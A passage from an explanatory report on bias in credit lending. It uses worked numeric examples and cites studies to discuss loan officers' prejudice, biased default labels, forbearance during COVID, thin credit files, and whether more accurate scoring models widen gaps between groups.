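Prejudice and stereotypes fit the evidence less well. Immigrants usually dealt with officers from their own background, and the officers themselves tended to be older. Immigrants were also about twice as likely as native-born applicants to be among the most profitable quarter, so there was little basis for a stereotype of immigrants as bad customers.

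The officers' experience is the most relevant evidence on the self-correction claim. Officers who already worked for the lender when the data began were no less biased than newer ones and, if anything, more biased against immigrants. They were worse at choosing profitable customers but slightly better at avoiding early defaults, so experience seems to have improved their judgment only on the outcome they were paid for.

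#### What a model would learn

To find out what officers were trying to achieve, the researchers compared stricter officers with two machine learning models, one trained to predict early default and the other long-run profit. They started with the loans made by the most lenient fifth of officers and asked what would happen if stricter officers or either model rejected another 8.5% of applicants.

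| Who chooses the extra rejections | Change in default rate | Change in long-run profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter officers | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| Model with all the recorded data | −4.8 points | +£38 |
| Model without nationality, age or sex | −3.9 points | +£33 |
| Credit score alone | −0.5 points | +£9 |

The stricter officers reduced defaults but lost money, and rejecting applicants at random would have been more profitable. In the table, the officers achieved only about half of the full model's reduction in defaults, although Dobbie and colleagues describe them as nearly as good as the model. The table still shows that they were screening for default, not profit.

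The model trained on profit ranked applicants much better. Using it for borderline decisions would have raised profit by about 61% per applicant. Using it for everyone would have raised profit by 21%, assuming the model correctly predicts profit for people who never borrowed. To test the model for bias, the researchers checked whether immigrants earned the lender more than native-born customers with the same predicted profit. The immigrants did not, and the researchers found no bias by age or sex either. This test covers only people whose profitability the lender could observe.

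Dobbie and colleagues did not run the same bias test on the model trained on early default, but that model would probably tend to repeat the officers' bias. If Rosa and a native-born applicant have the same predicted profit, Rosa is more likely to have the higher predicted risk of early default, so the model would tend to rank her lower.

Removing bias as measured by profit does not necessarily benefit borrowers. The lender's most profitable customers were people who kept topping up loans at about 600% interest, and a model trained on profit would identify more of them among immigrants and older people. Dobbie and colleagues say they cannot estimate how the bias affected borrowers' welfare, because the effects of high-cost credit are largely unknown. An immigrant who was rejected but would have been profitable for the lender may have been better off without the loan.

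### Loan terms that cause default

Higher interest rates raise loan payments, which can cause people to default. A lender that wrongly considers a group risky and charges it more may therefore cause some of the defaults it predicted, and its records will then seem to justify the higher rate.

How far a price confirms itself depends on how strongly borrowers respond to it. Suppose a lender adds two percentage points of annual interest for each extra point of predicted default. It overestimates group B's default rate by 5 points, so it charges group B 10 points more than group A. If each point of interest raises default by k points, the gap in the next set of records is

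5 × 2 × k

When k is 1/2, the gap is 5 points, exactly as the lender predicted, and retraining never corrects the mistake. When k is 1/12, the gap is only 0.8 points. The lender retrains its model and lowers group B's surcharge to 1.7 points. The gap in the next set of records is about 0.1 points, and the mistake largely disappears after two rounds.

The outcome is different if part of the surcharge has nothing to do with risk. Suppose the lender charges group B 10 points more interest because its members rarely compare offers. With k at 1/12, this raises their default rate by 0.8 points. The model treats the increase as extra risk and adds another 1.7 points of interest, which causes more defaults. The surcharge eventually settles at 12 points and the default gap at 1 point. The model predicts this gap correctly, but the lender's own pricing caused it.

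#### How much price affects default

It is hard to measure k from ordinary loan records because lenders charge risky people more to begin with. Setting prices at random solves this problem. *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) analyses an experiment in which a large Mexican bank randomly assigned 144,000 cardholders to interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% and to minimum monthly payments of 5% or 10% of the debt. The card was aimed at people with little or no history of formal borrowing, and the experiment ran for 26 months from March 2007.

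Cutting the interest rate from 45% to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points, compared with a base default rate of 19%. That is one-twelfth of a point for each point of interest, the smaller value of k in the example. Experts had expected a larger effect, with regulators at Mexico's central bank predicting an average reduction of 8.6 points. Doubling the minimum payment raised default by 0.8 points during the experiment but lowered it by 1 point afterwards, possibly because borrowers had built up less debt.

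The interest rate had no effect on default among the bank's newest customers. This is encouraging because lenders are most likely to misjudge people they know little about. If a lender overcharges new borrowers by mistake, their repayment may reveal the error and allow the lender to correct it.

Losing a job raised the chance of default by 7.6 percentage points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point change in interest over the same period. Castellanos and colleagues attribute the difference to how much money each change took from the borrower. For every 1,000 pesos lost, the chance of default rose by 0.36 to 0.51 points, whether the cause was a lost job, a higher rate or a higher minimum payment.

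A loan's price can have a large effect on whether borrowers fall behind when it greatly changes their required payments. Fuster and Willen (2017), in *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, studied American adjustable-rate mortgages whose payments fell sharply when market interest rates dropped. Cutting the required payment in half reduced the rate at which borrowers fell behind by about 55%.

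Most measured price gaps between groups are far smaller. Bartlett and colleagues first estimated a gap of 0.08 percentage points for American mortgages. On a 30-year loan of $200,000 at 5%, that gap adds about $10 to a monthly payment of $1,074. An increase of less than 1% is unlikely to cause many defaults.

Car loans are a counterexample, because higher interest rates did not produce the extra defaults that would have justified them. Butler, Mayer and Weston, in *Racial Disparities in the Auto Loan Market*, found that minority borrowers in the United States paid interest rates 0.7 percentage points higher than comparable borrowers but defaulted less. A model trained on those defaults could have revealed that lenders were overcharging minorities.

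#### When borrowers use different lenders

The danger is greater when groups borrow from different kinds of lenders. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (2025) cites evidence that minority borrowers are more likely to take loans from high-interest lenders than other borrowers with the same credit scores.

In Uruguay, banks charged about 56% interest and finance companies about 130%. *Consumer Debt and Poverty*, by Bertoletti, Borraz and Sanroman, compares borrowers who were eligible for social assistance with those who were not. Among eligible borrowers, 75% of the less poor group and 83% of the poorest had defaulted at least once, compared with about 44% of other borrowers. The researchers attribute at least 30% of the gap in default risk to interest rates.

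This is weaker evidence than the Mexican experiment. Bertoletti and colleagues did not have the interest rate on each loan, so they assigned one rate to all bank loans and another to all loans from finance companies. Finance companies also lend more quickly and with fewer requirements, so their customers may have defaulted more for reasons unrelated to the interest rate.

High interest rates could also attract riskier people, who accept an expensive loan because they do not expect to repay it. An experiment in South Africa tested this by advertising different rates at random, then giving some customers the same low rate regardless of the one advertised. According to a summary by the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action, people who had responded to a higher advertised rate were no more likely to default than those who had responded to a lower one. At that lender, at least,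 high rates did not seem to attract people who were already riskier.

### Unequal help for borrowers who fall behind

When a borrower misses a payment, the lender can allow paused or reduced payments for a time (forbearance), change the loan's terms permanently, or demand the money at once. Each choice affects whether the borrower defaults, and some also affect whether a default is recorded.

The COVID-19 pandemic showed how large the effect on records can be. In 2020 the US government allowed anyone with a federally backed mortgage to request forbearance without proving hardship. Borrowers who had been up to date before the pandemic still appeared up to date in credit bureau records while they paid nothing. More than 8 million borrowers used the programme, and most lenders of other mortgages adopted similar rules.

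An, Cordell and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality in the Time of COVID-19*, combined data on borrowers' race with records of the payments they actually made. This allowed them to separate two outcomes that a default record normally treats as one:

- nonpayment, when the borrower misses a payment for any reason
- delinquency, when the borrower misses a payment and is not in forbearance.

Between April and December 2020, minority borrowers were twice as likely as White borrowers to miss payments. After the researchers adjusted for the usual risk factors, nonpayment was still about 40% higher among Black borrowers than among White borrowers. But minority borrowers were also more likely to enter forbearance, both overall and among people who had missed a payment.

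In later slides titled *Mortgage Market Inequality*, An, Cordell and Lee report that nonpayment rose by about 5 percentage points more for Black and Hispanic borrowers than for White borrowers between 2019 and 2020. Delinquencies reported to credit bureaus moved in the opposite direction. A model trained on the bureau records would have scored minority borrowers as if they were coping relatively well while their difficulties were growing.

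This is the opposite of the extensions example, because relief hid more of minority borrowers' missed payments. Nonpayment is also an imperfect label. By August 2022, around 80% of borrowers who had entered forbearance were up to date again, with or without help, so counting all of them as defaulters would have exaggerated the lasting risk.

#### Who received relief

Two studies of the pandemic disagree about whether minority borrowers in difficulty received more relief than White borrowers in the same position, but neither found that they received less. One of them, *Racial Differences in Mortgage Refinancing, Distress, and Housing Wealth Accumulation during COVID-19* (Gerardi, Lambie-Hanson and Willen, 2021), found that forbearance rates were roughly equal across racial groups among people who had missed payments.

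Raw figures show a similar pattern. According to National Mortgage Professional's *CFPB Reports High Complaints And Racial Disparity In Loan Delinquencies* (2021), Black and Hispanic people made up 18% of the population studied, 27% of delinquent borrowers and 33% of borrowers in forbearance. They were still overrepresented among delinquent borrowers, though, so the reversal that An and colleagues found does not appear in these figures.

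Although groups had equal access to forbearance, Gerardi and colleagues also found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to refinance when interest rates fell. Borrowers who do not refinance keep making higher payments, and Fuster and Willen's results suggest that this raises their risk of default. The gap does not by itself show unequal treatment, because refinancing depends on borrowers' choices as well as lenders' approval.

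A borrower's record can also depend on which company collects the payments. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Intermediation Frictions in Debt Relief*, found that mortgage servicers, which collect payments on behalf of whoever owns the loan, varied widely in how much forbearance they provided. Small and non-bank servicers provided less. Easier access to forbearance increased nonpayment but reduced delinquencies outside the programme. Two borrowers with the same finances could therefore have different records, which would create label bias if one group's loans were more often with the less generous servicers.

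The pandemic programme was unusual because borrowers only had to ask for help to get it. Servicers normally have much more discretion about whom to help. A 2015 report by the American Civil Liberties Union and MFY Legal Services concluded that inadequate help from servicers put homeowners in mostly minority neighbourhoods of New York State at greater risk of losing their homes (National Mortgage Professional, *Report Charges Racial Bias in New York Loan Mod Servicing*, 2015). This is weak evidence because the report analysed complaints, which do not show how many borrowers asked for help or how servicers treated similar borrowers elsewhere.

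These studies show that relief can change or even reverse a gap in recorded defaults. None of them measured whether individual collectors grant extensions more readily to one group, so they don't show that collectors routinely behave as they do in the extensions example.

### Errors in credit records

A lender that takes its labels from a credit bureau depends on other companies to report what happened. Two kinds of error affect the recorded default rate. The bureau may never hear about a default, or it may record one for somebody who repaid. If d is the true default rate, s is the share of defaults that reach the record, and f is the share of good loans wrongly recorded as defaults, then

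recorded default rate = d × s + (1 − d) × f

The extensions example also fits this formula, with f at zero and s at 50% for group A and 75% for group B.

*How Costly is Noise?* (2021), a study of American consumer credit, describes how the share of defaults that are recorded can differ between groups. Some lenders do not report to the main credit bureaus, and disadvantaged groups may use these lenders more often. Suppose 20% of both groups default, but the bureaus learn of 90% of the defaults in group A and 70% of those in group B. The recorded default rates are then 18% and 14%, so group B appears safer.

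Errors in the other direction can cancel this out. If the bureau also wrongly records defaults for 5% of group B's good loans, the group's recorded rate becomes

20% × 70% + 80% × 5% = 18%

The two groups now have the same recorded rate, so comparing averages doesn't reveal a problem. But the record is wrong for 10 of every 100 borrowers in group B (six defaulters who weren't reported and four people who repaid but were recorded as defaulting), compared with two of every 100 in group A. A model trained on these labels will be worse at telling good borrowers from bad ones in group B, even though it predicts the group's average correctly.

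Errors also affect the data a model uses to judge new applicants, for instance if Rosa's file lists someone else's unpaid debt.

### Real differences caused by discrimination elsewhere

A correct default record can still reflect discrimination by someone other than the lender. Suppose employers dismiss immigrants first when business is slow. If immigrants are 10 percentage points more likely to lose their jobs, and job loss raises default by 7.6 points as it did in Mexico, immigrants' default rate will be about 0.8 points higher. A model that predicts this gap is accurate, because the borrowers do fail to repay, and changing the labels to remove the gap would make its predictions worse.

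*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) separates the two situations in a simulation of lending to men and women. In one version, the gap in repayment is real, which the work calls historical bias. In the other, the recorded outcome differs from the true one, which it calls measurement bias. The model's accuracy kept falling as measurement bias increased, because the model could not detect that its labels were wrong. A lender that sees only the recorded gap cannot tell which kind of bias produced it.

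People disagree about whether a lender is responsible for a real difference in risk that it did not cause. One view is that the lender's duty is to judge risk accurately. If it ignores a real risk, it will lose money or charge other customers more, and some of the people it approves will be harmed when they default. On this view, responsibility lies with the employers who discriminated and with the government.

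American courts have come close to this position by accepting creditworthiness as a justification for disparities. Coots and colleagues add that courts have rejected "market forces", such as one group's willingness to pay more, as a justification, but have not yet applied these principles to algorithmic pricing. The CFPB's 2026 rule against disparate-impact claims goes further in the lender's favour.

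The opposing view is that a lender makes an injustice worse when it acts on its effects. Rosa loses work because of an employer's prejudice, and then a lender refuses to finance the van that would let her earn more. Her income stays low, so she is a greater risk the next time she applies. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) argues that labels reflect undesirable disparities in society as well as faulty measurement. Someone who holds this view could accept that the model's prediction is accurate and still object to using it as the only basis for a decision.

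Both sides can agree that a lender should correct a record that is wrong. They disagree about the gap that remains and who should pay to reduce it. Defaults that result from the lender's own prices fall between the two cases, because the borrower really defaults but would have been less likely to on fair terms.

### Correcting a biased label

Recovering the true default rate from biased records always requires knowledge from outside those records, and the type of knowledge depends on the method. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that the methods researchers have proposed rely on simplifying assumptions.

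#### Choosing a better label

The most direct solution is to train the model on an outcome closer to what the lender wants to know. In the extensions example, the lender could use missed payments instead of recorded defaults, which would give a rate of 20% for both groups. An and colleagues similarly used servicers' payment data to measure nonpayment during the pandemic. This approach requires records of what borrowers paid, but many credit databases contain only the amounts due.

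The British lender could have used long-run profit instead of early default, but each result would have taken a year or two. If the lender also used the model to set prices, the model could learn to overcharge borrowers who rarely compare offers.

#### Adjusting for known errors

If the lender knows how often its records are wrong, it can reverse the formula for errors:

true default rate = (recorded rate − f) / (s − f)

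This gives 10% / 0.5 = 20% for group A and 15% / 0.75 = 20% for group B. The result is very sensitive to what the lender believes about its collectors.

| Assumed share of group B's struggling borrowers who got extensions | Corrected default rate for group B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 25% (the true share) | 20% |
| 40% | 25% |
| 50% | 30% |

The lender can find the right row by checking a random sample of its files by hand. With a sample of 800 struggling borrowers from group B, it could estimate the share with extensions to within about 3 points, which would put the corrected default rate between roughly 19% and 21%. The staff checking the files must be able to see the missed payments and must judge both groups by the same standard.

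A single correction for each group works only if collectors treat everyone within the group alike. If they give extensions mainly to homeowners, the lender needs separate corrections for homeowners and renters, or its model will still underestimate the risk of homeowners. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* describes the same problem with a related method, which leaves the labels unchanged and gives each group its own cut-off. Separate cut-offs worked well in its simulation, where the errors followed a simple pattern, but would work less well if the errors also depended on other facts about the borrower.

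In the extensions example, a cut-off of 12% for group A and 18% for group B would treat the groups equally, since each is 1.2 times the group's recorded rate. But the lender has to know that the groups' true default rates are equal before it can choose these cut-offs. If group B's borrowers really were riskier, the same cut-offs would favour them. Setting a cut-off by race or national origin would also be disparate treatment.

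#### Adjusting for price

To remove the effect of price, the lender estimates how each group would have repaid on the same terms. In the earlier example, group B pays 12 points more interest and defaults 1 point more often. With k at 1/12, price explains the whole gap:

1 − 12 × 1/12 = 0

This method requires a causal estimate of k from similar borrowers with a similar loan, because the effect can differ widely between groups. In the Mexican study, the average effect across all cardholders would explain the whole gap, but the effect on the newest customers was zero and would explain none of it. A lender can get its own estimate by varying prices at random, but some customers will then pay more than others purely by chance.

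#### Changing how the lender treats borrowers

The lender can also remove the cause of the bias, for example by replacing collectors' discretion with a written rule on who gets an extension. The lender needs to know that the rule treats similar borrowers alike, but not how biased the collectors were. If half of the struggling borrowers in each group now receive extensions, the recorded default rate on new loans will be 10% for both groups.

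The old records remain biased, so the lender should discard them or give them less weight. If it keeps 1,000 old loans to group B and adds 1,000 new ones, the group's recorded default rate falls only from 15% to 12.5%. After 9,000 new loans, it is 10.5%. More data do correct the mistake once the lender treats both groups the same way, as long as it still lends to group B.

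## Groups with little credit history, and what more accurate models do

Even when default records are correct, they can correct a model's bias only if credit files describe every group equally well. Suppose Rosa has paid her rent on time for years, but her credit record shows only one card, opened last spring. Lenders call this a thin credit file. The model can't distinguish her from less reliable people with equally short records, so it predicts roughly the average default risk for all of them.

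### How a thin file hides good borrowers

Suppose 70 of every 100 applicants would repay in each of two groups, A and B. The lender again earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $300 on a default, so its cut-off is a 75% chance of repaying. Everyone in group A has a full credit file, but half of group B has a thin one.

| Group | File | Applicants | Would repay | Predicted chance of repaying | Decision |
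|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full, strong | 60 | 54 | 90% | Approve |
| A | Full, weak | 40 | 16 | 40% | Reject |
| B | Full, strong | 30 | 27 | 90% | Approve |
| B | Full, weak | 20 | 8 | 40% | Reject |
| B | Thin | 50 | 35 | 70% | Reject |

The lender approves 54 of the 70 good borrowers in group A (77%) but only 27 of the 70 in group B (39%). The model is calibrated, because each of its predictions is correct on average. Approved borrowers in both groups repay 90% of the time, so the lender can't detect the problem from its own loans. More records of the same kind would make the lender more certain that 70% of people with thin files repay, but wouldn't help it identify which people those are.

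Thin files do not always reduce a group's access to loans. If the lender needed only 65% of borrowers to repay, it would approve all 50 thin-file applicants and lend to 80 members of group B, compared with 60 of group A. A lack of information hurts people whose group's average repayment rate is below the cut-off and can help those whose group's average is above it.

### How much noise there is in American credit records

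The CFPB has estimated that 11% of American consumers have no credit score, as Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) note in *Credit Scores*. Young people, people on low incomes and minorities are overrepresented among them. Many other consumers have a score that predicts their behaviour poorly.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, the economists Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson measured how much less accurate credit scores are for some groups. They used TransUnion credit records for 50 million people from 2009 to 2017, linked to marketing and property data. They used names and addresses to estimate whether each person belonged to a minority, and defined low-income applicants as the poorest quarter of mortgage applicants.

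Credit bureau records can partly solve the problem of selective labels. Rejected mortgage applicants usually have other debts, so researchers checked whether each applicant fell 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home equity loan in the two years after applying. More than 90% of applicants had at least one loan on their record. Among people who did get mortgages, falling behind on these other debts was closely related to mortgage default.

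The score was 7% less accurate at ranking minority applicants by risk than at ranking other applicants, and 9% less accurate for low-income applicants than for better-off ones.

#### What the noise costs applicants

To turn these differences into loan decisions, Blattner and Nelson modelled a lender that combines a credit score with everything else it knows about the applicant. Like the lender in Philippon's model, it adjusts the group's average more when the individual evidence is more precise. If the score is the only evidence, then

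weight on the score = h / (h₀ + h)

Here h is the precision of the score and h₀ measures how tightly people cluster around their group's average. The researchers estimated that the standard deviation of the noise was 2.2 times as large in minority applicants' scores as in other applicants' scores. Precision is the inverse of the variance, so minority applicants' scores were about a fifth as precise (1 / 2.2² = 0.21).

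Suppose h₀ is 1 for everyone and h is 4 for non-minority applicants, which makes h about 0.83 for minority applicants. The weights are then 80% for non-minority applicants and 45% for minority applicants, so if an applicant scores 10 points above their group's average, the lender raises its estimate by 8 points for a non-minority applicant and 4.5 points for a minority applicant.

The researchers also needed to know how risky borderline applicants were. A US law, the Community Reinvestment Act, requires regulators to examine how well banks serve poorer areas. Just before an examination, banks make more loans in those areas, lending to people they would otherwise have narrowly rejected. Among these extra borrowers, 6.9% of minority borrowers and 6.3% of others defaulted. The rates were close enough that Becker's outcome test showed no sign of prejudice. The noise was a problem even though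 the banks appeared to hold both groups to the same standard.

In the model, lenders approved about 35% of minority applicants and more than 50% of other applicants. Making minority applicants' scores as precise as everyone else's raised their approval rate by 8 percentage points and closed about half the gap. Nearly half of the increase came from applicants the lender would have approved had it known their true risk.

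The same change raised approvals of low-income applicants by only 0.8 points, because better scores identified bad borrowers whom lenders had been approving as well as good ones they had been rejecting. The estimate for this group is less certain because the examinations had a weaker effect on lending to it.

Both figures come from a simulation in which Blattner and Nelson assumed that credit scores were more accurate. They based the simulation mainly on refinancing loans in poorer areas and left out interest rates. It shows how much the missing information would help, but not how a lender could obtain it.

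### Whether a better algorithm can make up for thin files

Noise could come from the algorithm or from the data. A credit-scoring company is not allowed to use race, so its model has to apply the same rules to everyone, even if the same entry in a credit record means different things in different groups. A model may also fit the majority best because most of its training records come from the majority. Changing the model would help with either problem.

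Blattner and Nelson tested both explanations on 364,979 mortgage applicants, using up to 219 facts from each credit record. They trained separate models for each group, then trained models in which every group counted equally. They repeated the tests with a simple regression and two machine learning methods. The gaps in accuracy barely changed. The separate models also used similar facts in similar ways, so using a single model for all groups was not what made predictions less accurate for the minority.

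The contents of the files mattered far more. The score's accuracy was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minorities were about twice as likely to have only one or two accounts. Scores were also less accurate for people who had defaulted before and for those who had never had a mortgage. Differences in file length, past defaults and types of account together explained 46% to 53% of the accuracy gap.

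The rest of the gap was largest among people with no past defaults, whose first default is hard to predict. Label bias could explain part of it, because some lenders do not report to the main bureaus, which causes errors in the data. Another possible reason is that poorer and minority workers have less stable incomes. Someone who defaults after suddenly losing work may have had a perfect credit record until then.

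Albanesi and Vamossy reached a more hopeful conclusion when they compared a widely used credit score with a model trained on Experian credit records for a million American households. To imitate real forecasting, they trained the model on one quarter's records and tested it on records from two years later. Its average accuracy was about 0.91, compared with 0.85 for the credit score. The improvement was greatest for young, low-income and minority borrowers, partly because the model was better at assessing people with little credit history.

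The model gave less weight than conventional scores do to features that count against newcomers. The length of a person's credit history accounted for 8% of the variation in its rankings, compared with a reported 15% for conventional scores. Recent applications for credit accounted for 5% instead of 10%. If Rosa is new to American credit and looking for her first loan, a conventional score penalises her for both her short history and her recent applications.

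The two studies differ on whether credit files contain useful information that existing scores miss. Blattner and Nelson's machine learning models in *How Costly is Noise?* performed about as well as the commercial score, which suggests that little such information remained. Albanesi and Vamossy found much more of it. They studied everyone with a credit record, not just mortgage applicants, and their data included the 2007–2009 crisis, when the conventional score did unusually badly. They also compared a new model with an old score, whereas Blattner and Nelson tested whether the gap in accuracy between groups disappeared. Accuracy can improve most for minorities and still be lower for them than for everyone else.

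Their evidence is weaker on race than on age and income, because their records included postcodes but not race. They also measured how people ranked, not whether a lender would have approved them.

### Who gains when predictions improve

A more accurate model can widen the gap between groups in two ways. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) call them flexibility, which means finding more complicated relationships between risk factors and default, and triangulation, which means inferring a trait the lender left out, such as race, from the remaining data.

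A model's flexibility alone can create a gap. Suppose the risk of default depends only on an applicant's debt-to-income ratio. A simple model assumes that risk rises in a straight line with that ratio, while a flexible one can follow the true curve.

| Debts relative to income | Applicants from A | Applicants from B | Simple model's predicted default | Flexible model's predicted default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
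| Low | 40 | 60 | 2% | 4% |
| Medium | 70 | 30 | 10% | 6% |
| High | 40 | 60 | 18% | 20% |
| Average for A | | | 10% | 9.2% |
| Average for B | | | 10% | 10.8% |

The simple model overestimates the risk of people with medium debts, who mostly belong to group A. The flexible model corrects this, and group B now looks riskier on average. The flexible model gives two people with the same debts the same prediction whichever group they belong to, so it has not inferred anyone's group.

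More accurate predictions may not help every group if the accuracy comes from triangulation, in which a model infers group membership from other data. Suppose groups C and D are equally large, all their members have thin files, and 80% of group C and 60% of group D would repay. A model that cannot tell the groups apart predicts 70% for everyone. The lender then adds the name of each applicant's college, which reveals the group perfectly. The predictions become 80% for group C and 60% for group D, which is more accurate overall. With a cut-off of 75%, the lender approves everyone in group C and nobody in group D, including the 60% of group D who would repay.

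Fuster and colleagues compared traditional and machine learning predictions of default on American mortgages. Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning. When the researchers used the predictions to set interest rates in a simple model of the credit market, machine learning increased the differences in rates between and within groups. They attributed most of this increase to the greater flexibility of the machine learning models.

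Blattner and Nelson found that fitting a model to each group separately made little difference to its predictions, which also supports that explanation. They report similar estimates by Fuster and colleagues. If inferring race were very useful to a model, telling it each applicant's group should improve its predictions noticeably. Deleting traits such as race, or the clues to them, would therefore do little to reduce the wider gaps in the mortgage data, because most of those gaps came from better use of ordinary risk factors.

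#### Why averages and individuals can move in opposite directions

*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence on what a more accurate credit score would do. The researchers linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people, so they knew each person's race and, for many, their parents' income.

| Comparison | Black | White |
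|---|---|---|
| People aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650: share who fell 90 days behind on a debt within four years | 61% | 47% |
| People who did not fall behind in the following four years: average score | 71 points lower than White | – |

The scores are too generous to Black borrowers by the first comparison, but unfair to Black people who repay by the second. Both can be true because average rates of late payment differ between the groups and the score predicts individual repayment imperfectly. The same pattern appeared between people whose parents were in the poorest fifth and those whose parents were in the richest fifth.

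A more accurate score could therefore lower a group's average while raising the scores of members who reliably repay. The first comparison suggests the average gap would grow, which fits the results of Fuster and colleagues better than those of Albanesi and Vamossy. The linked census data on race deserve more weight than postcodes, because Bakker and colleagues found smaller gaps when they averaged their own data by area, as a researcher with only postcodes has to do.

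Even among people with no late payments between 1997 and 2020, some of the difference remained, with Black people's scores in 2012 about 13 points lower than White people's. Since the score uses only the credit file, something else in the file must explain the gap, such as the age of the accounts or how much of their credit limit people used.

### A European lender that tried stronger models

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested whether stronger models widen disparities at a digital lender in Southern Europe. The data covered 20,000 applications, with a default rate of 15.2% over 12 months. None of the models used sensitive traits. The disadvantaged group was defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic position.

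The disparate-impact ratio in the table is the disadvantaged group's approval rate divided by the other applicants' rate. If a lender approves 60% of the other applicants, a ratio of 0.67 means it approves about 40% of the disadvantaged group.

| Model | Accuracy | Disparate-impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |
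| With reweighing | 1.1 points lower than without it | 0.85 |

The neural network predicted default better than the simpler regression but approved relatively fewer people from the disadvantaged group. Two adjustments more than reversed this drop in approvals. Reweighing changes how much each past applicant counts during training, so that group membership and default are uncorrelated in the weighted data. In adversarial debiasing, a second model is trained to predict each applicant's group from the first model's predictions, and the first model is trained to make this harder. The network still predicted default more accurately than the regression after adversarial debiasing.

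Blattner and Nelson found that reweighting their data made almost no difference, but they measured a different outcome from Alcarva. They gave each group equal influence and checked whether predictions became more accurate for minorities, while Alcarva measured how many people in each group the lender would approve. The results can differ because changing who gets loans is much easier than learning more about applicants.

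In the thin-file example, a lender could raise group B's approval rate to 80% by approving all 50 thin-file applicants. It would still not know which of them would repay, and would lose an average of $20 per loan on them. A small loss of accuracy can therefore cost a lender a lot of money, depending on which loans it adds.

A low approval ratio also does not prove that a model is unfair. ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, distinguishes disparity from bias and discrimination, and says that deciding whether a disparity is discrimination requires a judgment about its context. The gap in true positive rates, meaning the share of good borrowers in each group who are approved, is more informative here. Under the logistic regression, this rate was 16.5 points lower for the disadvantaged group, so the lender would have missed a larger share of that group's good borrowers. This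 is good evidence that the problem and a partial remedy exist at one lender, but the size of either could differ elsewhere.

### Adding rent, bank and education records

If thin credit files are the problem, the obvious solution is to add information. Equifax's *Driving Efficiency and Resilience in the Mortgage Industry* (2025) calls for mortgage lenders to use records of rent and utility payments. Equifax, a credit bureau, has a commercial interest in lenders using more data, but the argument for adding information does not depend on Equifax's claims.

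Suppose the lender in the first example obtains rent records for the 50 thin-file applicants in group B, all of whom it had been rejecting. Thirty have always paid on time, and 90% of them would repay a loan. The other 20 have often paid late, and 40% of them would repay. The lender can now approve the 30 who paid on time, without rejecting anyone it used to approve. It then lends to 60 members of each group, including 54 of the 70 in each who would repay.

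With the 65% cut-off, the lender had been approving all 50, so using the new records would make it reject 20 of them, eight of whom would have repaid. Extra data help a group's good borrowers only if the new records distinguish them from bad ones, and the records may not do that for someone who paid the rent late after an illness.

Some evidence suggests that information from outside the credit file reduces mistakes. When Blattner and Nelson simulated a mortgage market in which lenders saw only credit scores, the gaps between groups in wrongful rejections grew. The information they removed included debts relative to income, down payment size and whatever staff had learned by dealing with applicants. Automated underwriting that ignored this information could therefore reject more minority applicants who would have repaid than a loan officer would.

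Other changes to credit data have helped less. Blattner and Nelson added records of payday loans, which are small, expensive loans usually missing from the main credit files. This did not narrow the accuracy gap, possibly because people who have trouble with payday loans are often already behind on debts the bureaus record. According to Bakker and colleagues, earlier reforms that removed bad marks from files or expanded reporting increased access to credit overall but left sizeable racial gaps. None of these tests measured how adding rent or bank records would affect each group.

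New data may also stand in for a protected trait. Bank statements can contain payments to a church or transfers to relatives abroad, and the name of a college can indicate an applicant's race or parents' wealth. The effect on reliable applicants depends on whether the data separate good borrowers from bad ones within a group. Rent records do so in the example, where two members of group B with identical credit files get different predictions. The college names in the earlier example give everyone in group D the same lower estimate, so a reliable applicant is further from approval than before.

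### Whether time closes the gap

A first loan adds an entry to Rosa's file, which no algorithm can do. Suppose the lender approves all 50 thin-file applicants in group B before it has any rent records, and each person's chance of repaying stays the same from one loan to the next. Thirty are reliable, with a 90% chance of repaying, and 20 have a 40% chance. The results of the first loan would separate the reliable borrowers from the others imperfectly.

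| Result of the first loan | Reliable people | Others | Predicted chance of repaying the next loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 repay | 27 | 8 | (27 × 90% + 8 × 40%) / 35 = 79% |
| 15 default | 3 | 12 | (3 × 90% + 12 × 40%) / 15 = 50% |

The 35 who repaid are now above the 75% cut-off, and 27 of them are reliable borrowers whom the lender could not identify from their thin files. But three reliable people defaulted through bad luck and now look worse than when they had no record. The lender lost $1,000 on the first loans and would earn about $500 on the second ones, so it recovers the loss only if enough of these customers stay for further loans.

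#### Loans that raise or lower credit scores

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, worked out when additional loans help a disadvantaged group and when they harm it. In their model, each applicant has a credit score x and a chance ρ(x) of repaying. A repaid loan raises the score by an amount c₊, and a default changes it by c₋, which is negative. The expected change for someone who gets a loan is

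Δ(x) = c₊ × ρ(x) + c₋ × (1 − ρ(x))

Scores stay the same for people the lender rejects. A lending policy's effect on a group's average score is the average change in score across everyone in the group.

Suppose repaying a loan adds 50 points to a borrower's credit score and defaulting subtracts 100. A loan then raises the borrower's expected score if the chance of repayment is above two-thirds, but the lender needs a 75% chance. In a group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 30 have a 70% chance and 50 have a 50% chance. The lender approves the safest applicants first.

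| Share of the group approved | Change in the group's average score | Lender's profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +7.0 | $12 |
| 50% | +8.5 | $6 |
| 80% | +1.0 | −$24 |
| 100% | −4.0 | −$44 |

A lender that cares only about profit approves 20% of the group. Approving 50% would help the group more, but approving 80% would help it less than approving 20%, and approving everyone would lower its average score. A rule that made the lender approve the same share of every group could produce any of these results, depending on how many people it approved in other groups.

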